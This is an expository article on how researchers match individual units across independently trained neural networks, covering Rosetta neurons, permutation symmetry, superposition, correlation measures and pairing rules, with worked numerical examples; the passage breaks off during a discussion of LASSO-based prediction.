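# Matching Units Across Independently Trained Neural Networks: Rosetta Neurons and Network-to-Network Translation

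## What it means for units in two networks to correspond

An artificial neural network is a function made of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights, adds constants and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. Training adjusts the weights until the final output fits the data. Networks trained separately on the same task often perform about equally well. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights, and they scored between 58.65% and 58.84% on the validation images.

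Two networks with equal scores may not compute the same things on the way to an answer, and if they do, they may compute them in different places. A dog's nose might activate unit 12 in one network and unit 655 in another, or it might activate no single unit in either and appear only as a pattern across many units. Researchers look for correspondence in two ways. One is to search a collection of networks for single units that respond alike, called Rosetta neurons. The other is to train another network to translate one network's internal state into another's. What either method can establish depends on what "correspond" means.

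### Units, activation maps and latent representations

A *unit*, or neuron, is one coordinate of a layer's activations. In a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters over every position of an image, a unit is a channel, which holds one filter's value at each position. Transformers, the architecture of current language models and many vision models, alternate attention layers with MLP layers. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron in a transformer as one coordinate of the MLP layer's hidden vector, read just after the nonlinearity.

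A unit's *activation map* gives its value at each position in an image, or at each token (a word or word fragment) in a text. If a unit responds to noses, its map has high values where a nose appears and low values elsewhere.

Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Network-to-Network Translation with Conditional Invertible Neural Networks*, write a network as $f(x)=\Psi(\Phi(x))$, where $\Phi$ maps the input to the activations at a chosen layer and $\Psi$ maps those activations to the output. The full vector of activations at that layer, $z=\Phi(x)$, is the *latent representation*, and a unit is one entry of $z$. Much of the confusion about matching networks arises because something can be true of $z$ as a whole without being true of any single entry.

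### Swapping units changes nothing

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. The nonlinearity is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2),\qquad y=3h_1-h_2.$$

The input $(1,-1)$ gives $h=(1,0)$ and $y=3$. If we swap the two units along with their weights, we get $h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, $h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $y=-h_1+3h_2$. The same input now gives $h=(0,1)$, but $y$ is still 3, and the two networks give the same output for every other input too.

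The same holds at any width. Let $W_1$ and $b$ be the weights and constants going into the hidden layer, $W_2$ the weights going out, $\sigma$ the nonlinearity, and $P$ a permutation matrix, which reorders a vector's entries. Because $\sigma$ treats every coordinate alike, $\sigma(Pz)=P\sigma(z)$, and so

$$W_2P^{\top}\,\sigma(PW_1x+Pb)=W_2\,\sigma(W_1x+b).$$

Reordering the units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged, a property called *permutation symmetry*. A layer of $n$ units has $n!$ orderings, so the 96 channels in the first layer of Li and colleagues' classifier can be arranged in about $10^{150}$ ways that all give the same function. The task doesn't favour any ordering, so a unit's number has no meaning, and comparing unit 12 in one run with unit 12 in another is pointless.

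The size of a unit's activation is partly arbitrary as well. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) lists scaling and permutation as the two main symmetries. With ReLU, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. This is one good reason to compare units by correlation, as Li and colleagues did, since correlation does not depend on scale.

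### Rotating them usually does

Permuting units only relabels them, while rotating them mixes them together. If rotations preserved the network's function as permutations do, there would be no reason to expect any single unit to represent anything on its own.

Without the ReLU, the example becomes $y=3x_1-x_2$. We can replace the hidden coordinates with $u=x_1-x_2$ and $v=x_1+x_2$, which rotates them by 45 degrees and stretches them uniformly. The next layer can undo the change by computing $y=2u+v$, which equals $3x_1-x_2$. For the input $(1,-1)$, both versions give 4.

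With the ReLU restored, the two networks are no longer equivalent. The original network outputs 3 for $(1,-1)$. In the rotated network, $u=2$ and $v=0$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, so the output is $2\cdot2+0=4$. ReLU sets negative values to zero along each unit's axis, so rotating the axes changes which inputs it affects.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call the axes of a layer a *privileged basis* if a nonlinearity acts on each unit separately. Their example of a layer without one is a word embedding, the vector that represents a word inside a language model. Multiplying the embedding by an invertible matrix $M$ and the weights that follow by $M^{-1}$ can change every coordinate without changing the model's output, so it makes no sense to ask what coordinate 12 means. The question does make sense in a layer with a privileged basis. However, Elhage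 and colleagues state that such a basis does not guarantee that features line up with units, and in their experiments features often don't.

### One feature in a unit, or several

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on the image classifier InceptionV1, treats a feature as a direction in a layer's activation space, that is, a weighted combination of units. A single unit is the simplest case.

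A *monosemantic* unit responds to one feature. For example, some units in InceptionV1 respond to curves with a particular orientation and a radius of around 60 pixels. They respond only weakly to straight lines or sharp corners. When Olah and colleagues rotated an image of a curve, one unit's response faded and the unit for the next orientation began to respond. A *polysemantic* unit responds to several unrelated features. Unit 4e:55, also in InceptionV1, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images optimised to excite it contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so it doesn't seem to be detecting a subtle property that they share.

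The leading explanation for such units is *superposition*, in which a layer can store more features than it has units by spreading them over shared units. Elhage and colleagues trained a small model to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. The model stored only the two most important features, at right angles, when the features were present most of the time, but it stored more than two when each feature was rarely present.

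Suppose the two stored numbers represent the five features as directions spaced evenly round a circle, 72 degrees apart. To read a feature back, project the stored vector onto that feature's direction. If only one feature is present, its own reading is 1, its two neighbours' readings are 0.31, and the other two are −0.81. Adding a constant of −0.31 cancels the neighbours' false readings, and ReLU removes the negative ones. But if two features are present and a third lies between them, the absent feature has a reading of 0.62, which the constant can't fully cancel. The scheme therefore works well only when features seldom occur together. Each of the two stored numbers is non-zero for at least four of the five features, so it is about as polysemantic as it could be.

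Olah and colleagues found something similar in a full-sized network, InceptionV1. One layer has a unit that responds specifically to cars, and the next layer spreads the car feature across units that mostly respond to dogs.

Units can be hard to match because two networks may not pack the same features together. If one network stores cars alongside dogs and another stores cars alongside teapots, both have the car feature, but neither mixed unit has a good counterpart. In the analytical model behind their account of matching units, Dravid and colleagues assume that a unit mostly explained by one shared feature should recur across independently trained networks, while a unit that mixes many features can mix them in a way peculiar to its network. Toy experiments by Elhage and colleagues lend this assumption some support. In a model that had to compute absolute values for 100 features with 40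 units, the units for the most important features tended to stay monosemantic.

### Three claims that come apart

People who report that two networks "share representations" may be making any of three claims.

The strictest claim is that single units correspond, meaning that the activations of a unit in network A and a unit in network B rise and fall together over many inputs. If this held for every unit, a permutation matrix (plus some rescaling) would turn A's activations into B's. The search for Rosetta neurons tests this claim for some units. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) defines Rosetta neurons as two or more neurons in different models whose activations are positively correlated over a set of many inputs.

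A looser claim is that **groups of units span the same subspace**, meaning that a group in A and a group in B can form the same set of weighted sums. Li and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which one network spans the subspace of human faces with six filters and another spans it with five. A one-to-one pairing leaves one of the six without a partner, even though the two groups carry the same information about faces.

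The loosest kind of correspondence requires only that **one whole representation can be predicted from the other**, by any map and possibly only in part. Rombach and colleagues test this with an invertible translator, written as $z_\Theta=\tau(v\mid z_\Phi)$, where $z_\Phi$ is the source representation, $z_\Theta$ is the target representation, and the *residual* $v$ holds whatever the target contains and the source does not. For instance, a caption leaves many details of its picture unspecified, so one caption vector has to be compatible with many image vectors. A translator can do this well even if no unit in one network matches a unit in the other.

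If all units correspond, the subspaces coincide, and if the subspaces coincide, each representation predicts the other. Neither converse holds. Even two networks that give identical answers can fail all three tests. For example, networks A and B both compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Network A uses $a_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and $a_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$ and outputs $a_1+a_2$. Network B uses $b_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ and $b_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ and outputs $b_1-2b_2$.

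| Input | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Over the four inputs, each unit of A has correlation 0 with $b_1$ and −1/3 with $b_2$, so no unit in A matches a unit in B. The two subspaces share only one direction, the output. No map can predict B's hidden vector from A's alone, because A's is the same for (0, 0) and (1, 1) while B's is not. An *invariance* is a change in the input that leaves a representation the same, and B has a different one from A, since it does not distinguish (0, 1) from (1, 0). The residual of a translator from A to B would have to supply the distinction between (0, 0) and (1, 1).

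Training produces this kind of divergence too. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained two-unit ReLU networks on exclusive-or from random starts and got six distinct solutions in two families. For each family, they tabulated how similar the hidden layer makes each pair of inputs, and the two families' tables were nearly uncorrelated. They also proved that in networks with one hidden layer, adding units that cancel each other, duplicating units and rescaling them can bring the similarity table close to perfect agreement, or perfect disagreement, with any reference table without changing the function the network computes. This requires enough spare units and affinely independent inputs, which is normal for a modest number of images. For 100 images, 4,949 units beyond the minimum are enough.

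The same theory also gives some reason to expect matches. In a ReLU network of this kind, every boundary along which the function bends must keep at least one unit, however many useless units the network also has. The units needed to compute the function therefore persist even when the overall geometry does not. However, the surviving unit may respond on the opposite side of its boundary, and a search for positive correlations would then miss it.

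In the image classifiers of Li and colleagues, the share of units with no partner correlated above 0.5 rose from 17% in the first layer to 92% in the fourth. Some of these unmatched units could be predicted from a few of the other network's units together. A sparse linear map needed an average of 4.7 units to predict each first-layer unit and 2.5 to predict each second-layer unit. From the third layer on, even unrestricted linear maps predicted poorly, and Li and colleagues could not tell whether the representations differed or the fitting had failed.

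Yao and Feucht (2024), in the course notes *Universality*, contrast Rosetta neurons with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge in how similarly they represent different inputs. If the columns of a matrix $H$ hold the hidden vectors for a set of inputs, their pairwise inner products are $H^\top H$. Rotating the hidden space by an orthogonal matrix $O$ leaves these similarities unchanged, since $(OH)^\top(OH)=H^\top H$, but may change every unit. Agreement in these similarities is therefore not evidence that units match.

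### The universality hypothesis

The conjecture behind the search for shared units predates both methods. Its best-known wording comes from Olah and colleagues: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. They called the claim speculative and their evidence anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors, and detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, in four families of image classifier (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network) and in models trained on photographs of places rather than ImageNet. If the strongest form of the hypothesis held, researchers could hope for a periodic table of visual features that applied across models. If the hypothesis were mostly false, interpretability researchers would have to start over with each important model.

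Since features are directions in activation space, universality could be true even if very few units match, so a search for matching units tests a stricter version of it. A high correlation between two units also doesn't prove that they compute the same thing. Olah and colleagues give the example of a fur texture detector and a dog body detector, which would fire on many of the same images. They wanted researchers to characterise a feature first, then find it in many models, and ideally show that the same pattern of weights produces it in each.

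It is also not obvious why universality should hold. Theiss and colleagues question the common argument that hard tasks admit few solutions, so networks that solve them must end up alike. They argue that this need not follow when networks grow along with their tasks, because the spare units keep the range of possible representations wide. On their account, convergence needs some further pressure that selects among networks with the same function. They show that a preference for small weights can provide this pressure. Under certain conditions, it removes the useless units' contribution and weights each remaining feature by how much it matters to the output. Their theorem covers networks with a single hidden layer. For large trained networks, the evidence has to come from running two on the same inputs and comparing what their units do.

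## Choosing the inputs and lining up the activations

To compare two networks on the same inputs, researchers first have to choose the inputs and which activations to record. They also have to line up the positions, because networks tend to divide the same picture or sentence into different pieces.

### Which activations to record

*Rosetta Neurons* compares channels from all layers. It takes their values just after the ReLU or GELU (a smooth variant of ReLU that lets slightly negative values through), because the activation maps tend to be distinct at that point.

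Reading the activations before the nonlinearity could change the result. Suppose three inputs give one unit the values 5, −1 and −9 before ReLU, and give another unit 5, −9 and −1. The correlation is 0.35. After ReLU, both units have the values 5, 0 and 0, and the correlation is 1. Later layers receive only the values after ReLU, so the two units are interchangeable on these inputs.

Dravid and colleagues searched only MLP hidden units. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) had made the same choice in an earlier search through small language models. This is sensible because MLP hidden layers have a privileged basis, but the search will miss anything that two transformers share only in their attention heads or in the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to.

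### Which inputs to run

A discriminative model takes an image and produces a label or a numerical description of it, so two discriminative models can receive the same photographs, just as two language models can receive the same text.

A generative model outputs images instead of taking them as input. A generative adversarial network (GAN), for instance, turns a vector of random numbers $z$ into an image. *Rosetta Neurons* therefore uses images made by the generator. The procedure draws a random $z$, records the generator's activations while it produces the image, then passes the image to the discriminative model and records that model's activations. This gives activations from both networks for the same image.

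This doesn't work for two generators, because each has learned its own way of turning random numbers into pictures. The same $z$ might give a horse facing left in one and a close-up of a horse's head in the other. Making them produce the same picture would require a separate search for a suitable $z$ in each. *Rosetta Neurons* therefore links generators only through a discriminative model. If a unit in the discriminative model matches a unit in each generator, it connects those two units, though each match comes from a different set of pictures.

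The 2023 method also failed on diffusion models, which usually produce an image by removing noise over many steps. *Rosetta Neurons* suggests this may be because the noisy image entering each step determines the outcome more than any single unit does. Dravid and colleagues later found matches using diffusion models that generate an image in one step.

### Putting two activation maps on one grid

A unit's activation map might have 7 × 7 positions in one network and 56 × 56 in another. To correlate the two maps, we need a value from each at every position. *Rosetta Neurons* enlarges the smaller map to the size of the larger one by *bilinear interpolation*, which fills each new position with a weighted average of the nearest original values. For example, enlarging a 2 × 2 map to 3 × 3 with the corners held fixed gives

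$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&1&2\\0&2&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The centre is the average of all four original values, and each new value on an edge is the average of the two corners beside it.

Interpolating an activation map adds positions but no detail. A 7 × 7 map stretched to 56 × 56 has 3,136 positions but only 49 measurements, so it will correlate poorly with a map that traces a thin outline, even if both units respond to the same object.

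Vision transformers need the same treatment because different models cut images into square patches of different sizes. A 224 × 224 pixel image gives a 14 × 14 grid with 16-pixel patches and a 16 × 16 grid with 14-pixel patches. Dravid and colleagues dropped the class and register tokens, which don't correspond to any place in the image, and then interpolated to the larger grid. With 50,000 images, a 16 × 16 grid gives 12.8 million aligned positions.

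### Lining up text when tokenizers differ

Language models have a similar problem because each model family has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Gurnee and colleagues avoided it by comparing models from the same family, and they named tokenizer differences as an obstacle to comparing models from different families.

Dravid and colleagues align the two tokenizations using the bytes that encode the text. Each token covers an unbroken run of bytes. They split the text only at the boundaries that both tokenizers share, which gives aligned spans. For each span, they average a unit's activations over all the tokens that overlap it.

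For example, two made-up tokenizers could split the 11-byte word "unhappiness" differently. Tokenizer A splits it into "un", "happi" and "ness", with boundaries after bytes 2, 7 and 11. Tokenizer B splits it into "un", "happ" and "iness", with boundaries after bytes 2, 6 and 11. The shared boundaries after bytes 2 and 11 give two aligned spans, "un" and "happiness". Suppose a unit in network A has activations 0.2, 3.0 and 1.0 on its three tokens, and a unit in network B has 0.1, 2.6 and 1.6.

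| Aligned span | Values in A | Average in A | Values in B | Average in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| un | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| happiness | 3.0, 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.6, 1.6 | 2.1 |

The word contributes two pairs of numbers to the correlation, (0.2, 0.1) and (2.0, 2.1).

Averaging hides where in a span a unit responded, so a unit that responds only to "happi" and another that responds only to "ness" could end up with the same value for "happiness". The networks also receive slightly different text at each token. These models process text from left to right, so network A has received one more letter at "happi" than network B has at "happ". Still, the method let Dravid and colleagues compare models from four families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen-2.5).

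### A match is a claim about the inputs used

*Rosetta Neurons* builds a separate dictionary of matched units for each set of images. One covers a single ImageNet class, the Briard, a breed of sheepdog. Others cover goldfish, churches, cups of espresso, and a dataset of horses. A match in the Briard dictionary means that two units' activations rise and fall together over pictures of Briards. A unit that responds to dog noses might therefore match one that responds to any dark, round object, even though the two would disagree on photographs of traffic.

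The choice of images can also hide a real match. On a set of Briard photos, two excellent wheel detectors would stay near zero, and their correlation would reflect only small fluctuations. If a unit doesn't vary at all, its correlation with anything is undefined. A unit missing from the dictionary may therefore still have a perfect match that would show up on other images.

A narrow set of inputs can also make a unit look simpler than it is. The InceptionV1 unit that responds to cats and car fronts would look like a cat detector if all the pictures showed cats. Dravid and colleagues acknowledge that judgements about whether a unit is monosemantic depend on the inputs.

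Text has the same limitation. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that activates only in medical writing, and a corpus without medical writing could not have revealed it. The language-model researchers drew their text from the Pile, a large public collection. In the part that Dravid and colleagues used to classify what neurons respond to, about 46% of tokens came from formal or scientific sources, 12% from code, 4% from conversation and 3% from mathematics. Units that respond to mathematics therefore had far fewer chances to activate than units that respond to scientific prose.

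### How much data is enough

Rare features are one reason to use a lot of data. A unit that responds to one token in 100,000 will probably never respond in a sample of 1,000 tokens, but it will respond about 100 times in 10 million. A small sample also produces more high correlations by chance, especially when each unit has tens of thousands of candidate partners.

Published sample sizes vary widely. Gurnee and colleagues used 100 million tokens, while *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up on the smallest GPT-2 models, uses 5 million. Dravid and colleagues tested the effect of sample size on Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B by repeating the matching with between 1,000 and 100 million tokens. They measured how much each set of matches overlapped with the set from the next smaller sample, and the overlap increased steadily as the sample grew. They chose 10 million tokens to balance stability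 against computation, so some matches would presumably still change with more text.

They ran a similar test on 1 to 50,000 generated images, using a diffusion model and OpenCLIP, a model trained to relate images to captions. By 50,000 images, the number of matches had levelled off and successive sets were nearly identical. *Rosetta Neurons* had used 1,600 images for its dictionaries, although each dictionary covered a much narrower range of pictures.

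Both tests concern sample size, but stable matches can still depend on the kind of input. Dravid and colleagues had to use synthetic images because a diffusion model's activations exist only while it generates an image. The discriminative model may not have seen such images in training. To estimate the effect, they matched two discriminative models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, once on real images and once on generated ones.

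With 25,000 to 50,000 images, the generated set produced about 93% as many matches as the real set. The overlap between the two sets of matches, which is the number found in both divided by the number found in either, was roughly 0.8. So for every 100 matches on real images, generated images would give about 86 of the same matches and 7 new ones. Dravid and colleagues call the effect modest, but the experiment changes how the images were made and does not test what would happen with very different subjects.

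### What the comparison costs

The smallest models in the 2026 study have about 40,000 units and the largest about 2 million. Every unit in one network is a candidate partner for every unit in the other, so the number of correlations grows with the square of the size. At four bytes per correlation, the full table would take:

| Units in each network | Correlations | Memory for the table |
|---|---|---|
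| 40,000 | 1.6 billion | 6.4 GB |
| 2 million | 4 trillion | 16 TB |

The first table fits on a single large graphics processor (GPU). The second would need 25 times the combined memory of the eight 80 GB GPUs that Dravid and colleagues used for each pair of models. Storing the activations for 2 million units and 10 million tokens would take even more space, at 80 TB per network.

Running sums remove the need to keep the activations. If $x_i$ and $y_i$ are two units' activations at aligned position $i$, *Brief Note on Online Correlation Computation* (2020) writes their correlation over $n$ positions as

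$$\rho=\frac{\frac1n\sum x_iy_i-\bar x\,\bar y}{\sqrt{\frac1n\sum x_i^2-\bar x^2}\;\sqrt{\frac1n\sum y_i^2-\bar y^2}}.$$

This needs only $n$ and the sums of $x$, $y$, $x^2$, $y^2$ and $xy$. A program can update these with each batch of inputs and then discard the batch.

The subtractions can lose precision when a unit's average is large compared with its variation. For example, the values 10,000, 10,001 and 10,002 have a variance of 2/3. Their squares are around 100 million, where the standard four-byte number format can only represent multiples of 8, so the variance is lost to rounding. Welford's method avoids this by tracking the mean and accumulating deviations from it. Facebook Research's *neuraltrain.metrics.metrics.OnlinePearsonCorr*, which computes correlations batch by batch, uses this method.

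Running sums don't remove the table, however. Four of the totals belong to single units, but the sum of $xy$ is different for every pair. The documentation for another such tool, PySuricata's *Correlation Analysis*, accordingly gives a memory requirement that grows with the square of the number of variables. To avoid storing the whole table, a program can work through it in blocks:

1. Take 10,000 units from each network and set up a table of running sums for their 100 million pairs, which needs 0.4 GB.
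2. Go through all the inputs, adding each batch's products to the sums.
3. Convert the sums to correlations. For every unit in the block, on both sides, update a short list of its best candidates so far.
4. Discard the block's table and move on to the next block.

For two networks of 2 million units each, there are 40,000 blocks. If each of the 4 million units keeps its five best candidates, at eight bytes per candidate for a score and an index, the lists take 160 MB, or 1/100,000 of the full table. These lists are enough to find mutual nearest neighbours, because that test only checks whether each unit is on the other's list. The Python package pyNetCor computes correlations in chunks for data larger than memory and can search for the top candidates between two sets.

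Working in blocks saves memory, but the program needs each unit's activations again for every block that includes it, so it must either read them from disk or run the network again. Larger blocks reduce this repetition but need more memory. *Optimizing repeated correlations* points out that if you subtract each unit's mean and divide by its standard deviation once at the start, every correlation becomes a scaled dot product. A whole block can then be computed as one matrix multiplication, which is well suited to GPUs.

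Working in blocks doesn't reduce the number of multiplications, which is $4\times10^{19}$ for 4 trillion pairs and 10 million tokens. Dravid and colleagues report that, on eight GPUs, matching two models of around 100 million parameters took about 30 minutes (4 GPU-hours), and matching two of around 30 billion took about 24 hours (192 GPU-hours).

Gurnee and colleagues found that a neuron's best partner usually lies at a similar depth in the other network, so a search could compare only nearby layers. In a pair of 24-layer networks, comparing each layer with its counterpart and that layer's immediate neighbours covers 70 of the 576 layer pairs, or about 12%. This shortcut suits networks with the same architecture. *Rosetta Neurons* compares units across different layers because, in networks of different designs, the same concept may appear at different depths.

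## Scoring units and deciding which ones pair

After running two networks on the same inputs, researchers can compute a table of correlations between every unit in one and every unit in the other. They then need a pairing rule to turn the table into a list of matches. Two reasonable rules can give quite different lists from the same table, so a count of matches means little unless you know which rule produced it.

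### What correlation measures

Suppose two units have activations $u_t$ and $v_t$ at aligned position $t$, with means $\mu_u,\mu_v$ and standard deviations $\sigma_u,\sigma_v$ over all $N$ positions. Their *Pearson correlation* is

$$\rho(u,v)=\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\frac{u_t-\mu_u}{\sigma_u}\cdot\frac{v_t-\mu_v}{\sigma_v}.$$

Each fraction measures how many standard deviations a unit is above or below its own average. The product is positive when both units are above average or both are below. The result lies between −1 and 1, and it equals 1 only if one unit's activations are a positive multiple of the other's plus a constant.

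In an image network, $t$ runs over positions as well as images, so two units must respond at the same positions to have a high correlation. A unit for dogs' noses and a unit for dogs' tails would respond to many of the same photographs, but at different positions.

Dravid and colleagues print this standard form in *Rosetta Neurons*, but their formula leaves out the division by the number of positions, and they call the result a distance. The word "distance" can't be meant literally, because minimising it would select the most negatively correlated units, and the paper defines matches as positively correlated. The missing division can't be meant literally either, because without it a pair compared on a 56 × 56 grid would score about 64 times as high as an equally correlated pair on a 7 × 7 grid.

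Correlation doesn't depend on a unit's scale or average activation, which is useful because similar units can have very different activations. In one of the classifiers trained by Li and colleagues, a second-layer unit for horizontal lines has an average activation of 121.8, while similar units in two of the other networks average 27.2 and 26.9. Subtracting one unit's activations from another's would make these units look different, but their correlation can still be high.

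However, correlation only measures how well a straight line relates two units. Suppose $u$ takes the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often, and $v=|u-2|$, which gives 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2. Then $u$ determines $v$ exactly, but their correlation is 0. If $v$ instead has a higher threshold than $u$, and is 0 until $u$ reaches 4, where it is 1, the correlation is 0.71.

*Mutual information* can detect both relationships. It measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other:

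$$I(u;v)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

Li and colleagues repeated their matching with mutual information, which they estimated from 60,000 activation samples by sorting each unit's values into bins. Seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer stayed the same. Correlation, the simpler measure, seems to have been good enough for at least the strongest matches.

Another option is to ignore the size of the activations and record only whether a ReLU unit is active. Kutomanov (2026), in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, compares the sets of inputs that activate two units, using the *Jaccard distance*:

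$$d_J(S_u,S_v)=1-\frac{|S_u\cap S_v|}{|S_u\cup S_v|}.$$

If 40 inputs activate one unit, 50 activate another, and 30 activate both, the union contains 60 inputs and the distance is 0.5. Rescaling a unit or reshaping its response curve doesn't change this distance as long as the unit is active on the same inputs. However, a barely active unit counts the same as a strongly active one. The method is also limited to ReLU networks with the same architecture.

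### When one unit corresponds to several

Correlation also falls when one network mixes features that the other keeps apart. Suppose $b$ is the sum of three uncorrelated features, each with variance 1, and $a$ is one of those features. The covariance of $a$ and $b$ is 1 and the variance of $b$ is 3, so their correlation is $1/\sqrt3\approx0.58$. More generally, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, show that mixing $n$ features equally multiplies the correlation by $1/\sqrt n$. The correlation in this example would be 0.5 with four features and about 0.33 with nine.

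If two networks both mix features, their units may match only partially. Suppose one network groups the features as (1, 2), (3, 4) and so on, and the other groups them as (2, 3), (4, 5) and so on. Each unit then shares one feature with its best partner, and if the features are weighted equally, the correlation between the two units is 0.5.

To see whether training produces such differences, Longon and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The networks in each pair differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers could tell from the weights which features each neuron combined, and they compared neurons by their weights on the features that both networks represented. For almost every neuron, the best correlation was below 0.5, so the networks had combined the same features differently.

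A low correlation between two units can mean that the other network lacks the feature, or that it stores the feature together with others. The correlation alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

### Four rules applied to one table

The table below gives made-up correlations between three units in network A and three in network B.

| | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| a2 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
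| a3 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Units a1 and a2 both correlate strongly with b1, and a1 also correlates strongly with b2. Neither a3 nor b3 has a good partner. Four pairing rules give the following results:

| Rule | Pairs | Useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Best match from A | a1–b1, a2–b1, a3–b3 | Checking whether each unit in A has a counterpart in B |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, K = 1 | a1–b1, a3–b3 | Getting a short list of candidates from large networks |
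| Mutual nearest neighbours, K = 2 | a1–b1, a1–b2, a2–b1, a2–b2, a3–b3 | Finding groups of near-duplicate units |
| One-to-one assignment | a1–b2, a2–b1, a3–b3 | Reordering one whole layer to line up with another |

The best-match rule, also called *semi-matching*, pairs each unit in A with the unit in B that it correlates with most. Several units can share a partner, so the rule works even if A uses two units where B uses one. The result depends on which network the matching starts from. When it starts from B, b1 and b2 both pair with a1, and a2 has no partner.

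With mutual nearest neighbours, two units match only if each is among the other's K most similar units. The rule comes from work on finding a small image template within a larger picture. It can leave near-duplicates unmatched. At K = 1, for example, a2 has a correlation of 0.88 with b1 but no match, because a1's correlation with b1 is slightly higher. *Rosetta Neurons* uses K = 5 and then groups units that behave similarly.

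Increasing K recovers a2–b1 and a1–b2, but it also admits a2–b2, which has a correlation of only 0.20. Unit b2 has only one strong partner, so its second-best match is weak. Dravid and colleagues use K = 1 by default. They found more pairs with larger values, but the number of pairs still grew with model size at a similar rate.

One-to-one assignment gives every unit its own partner and maximises the total correlation. Here the best total is

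$$0.85+0.88+0.30=2.03.$$

Pairing a1 with b1 would leave a2 with b2, for a total of only 1.40, so the best assignment leaves out the strongest pair in the table. This makes sense for lining up whole layers, for instance before averaging the weights of two networks, which Li and colleagues suggested as a possible use, but less sense for finding the two most similar units. The rule also has to pair a3 with something, even if every candidate is a poor match.

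### Why mutual choice does not replace a threshold

Under the mutual rule, a3 and b3 match because each is the other's best option, even though their correlation is only 0.30. A straight-line prediction of one unit from the other explains 9% of its variance (the square of the correlation), compared with 81% for a1 and b1. Both pairs count equally in the total of two matches.

The mutual rule at K = 1 always returns at least one pair, even if the whole table is noise, because the largest correlation in the table is also the largest in its row and in its column.

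Chance could produce many more. Suppose the entries in an $n\times n$ table were independent random numbers. A pair would match if its entry were the largest of the $2n-1$ entries in its row and column, which has probability $1/(2n-1)$. The expected number of matches would be

$$\frac{n^2}{2n-1},$$

or just over half of $n$. That gives 1.8 matches for a three-by-three table and about 20,000 for two networks of 40,000 units. Correlations between real units are not independent. Units within a network correlate with each other, for example, and a few of them can be the nearest neighbours of very many others, so the true number of chance matches can be far lower. Researchers have to measure it with a null test, which runs the same procedure where no real correspondence can exist.

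A minimum correlation removes weak pairs such as a3–b3. Li and colleagues used 0.5, which they called a modest threshold. Neither *Rosetta Neurons* nor Dravid and colleagues include a minimum in their definition of a match. A minimum of 0.5 would wrongly exclude a unit that mixes five features equally, even if the other network has a separate unit for each feature, because the mixed unit's correlation with each of those units would be about 0.45.

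A threshold without the mutual rule isn't enough either. Keeping every pair above 0.5 would give a1–b1, a1–b2 and a2–b1, so three matches would cover only two units on each side. In a large network, ten near-duplicates in A and ten in B could produce 100 matches for one shared feature. It makes sense to use both the threshold and the mutual rule, and to report the correlations along with the count.

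### The first systematic comparison

In 2015, Li and colleagues applied several of these ideas to their four image classifiers. The classifiers followed the AlexNet architecture, with five convolutional layers and then three fully connected ones. The original AlexNet limited some connections so that it could run on two GPUs. Li and colleagues removed those limits so that any grouping of channels would come from training.

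They computed correlations over every image in ImageNet's validation set and every position in the activation maps. A first-layer channel has 55 × 55 positions, so the 50,000 images give about 151 million values per channel. They compared each layer only with the same layer in the other network.

In the first layer, semi-matching and one-to-one assignment gave most units the same partner, particularly the units with the highest correlations. Correlations ranged from around 0.3 for the worst matches to near 1 for the best. Where the two rules disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match than the semi-matching partner. Li and colleagues suspected that the networks had different numbers of units for the same feature, as in their example of six face filters in one network and five in the other.

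They next tried to predict each unit from several units in the other network. If $x$ and $y$ are the two networks' activations at the same position, the method, called *LASSO*, chooses a table of weights $W$ to minimise

$$\sum\|y-Wx\|^2+\lambda\sum_{i,j}|W_{ij}|.$$

The second term penalises large weights and pushes many of them to zero. With $\lambda=0$, every unit in one network can contribute to every prediction. As $\lambda$ increases, each prediction has to rely on fewer units. The next table gives the results for one pair of networks, with the lowest loss that Li and colleagues reported across six penalty settings.

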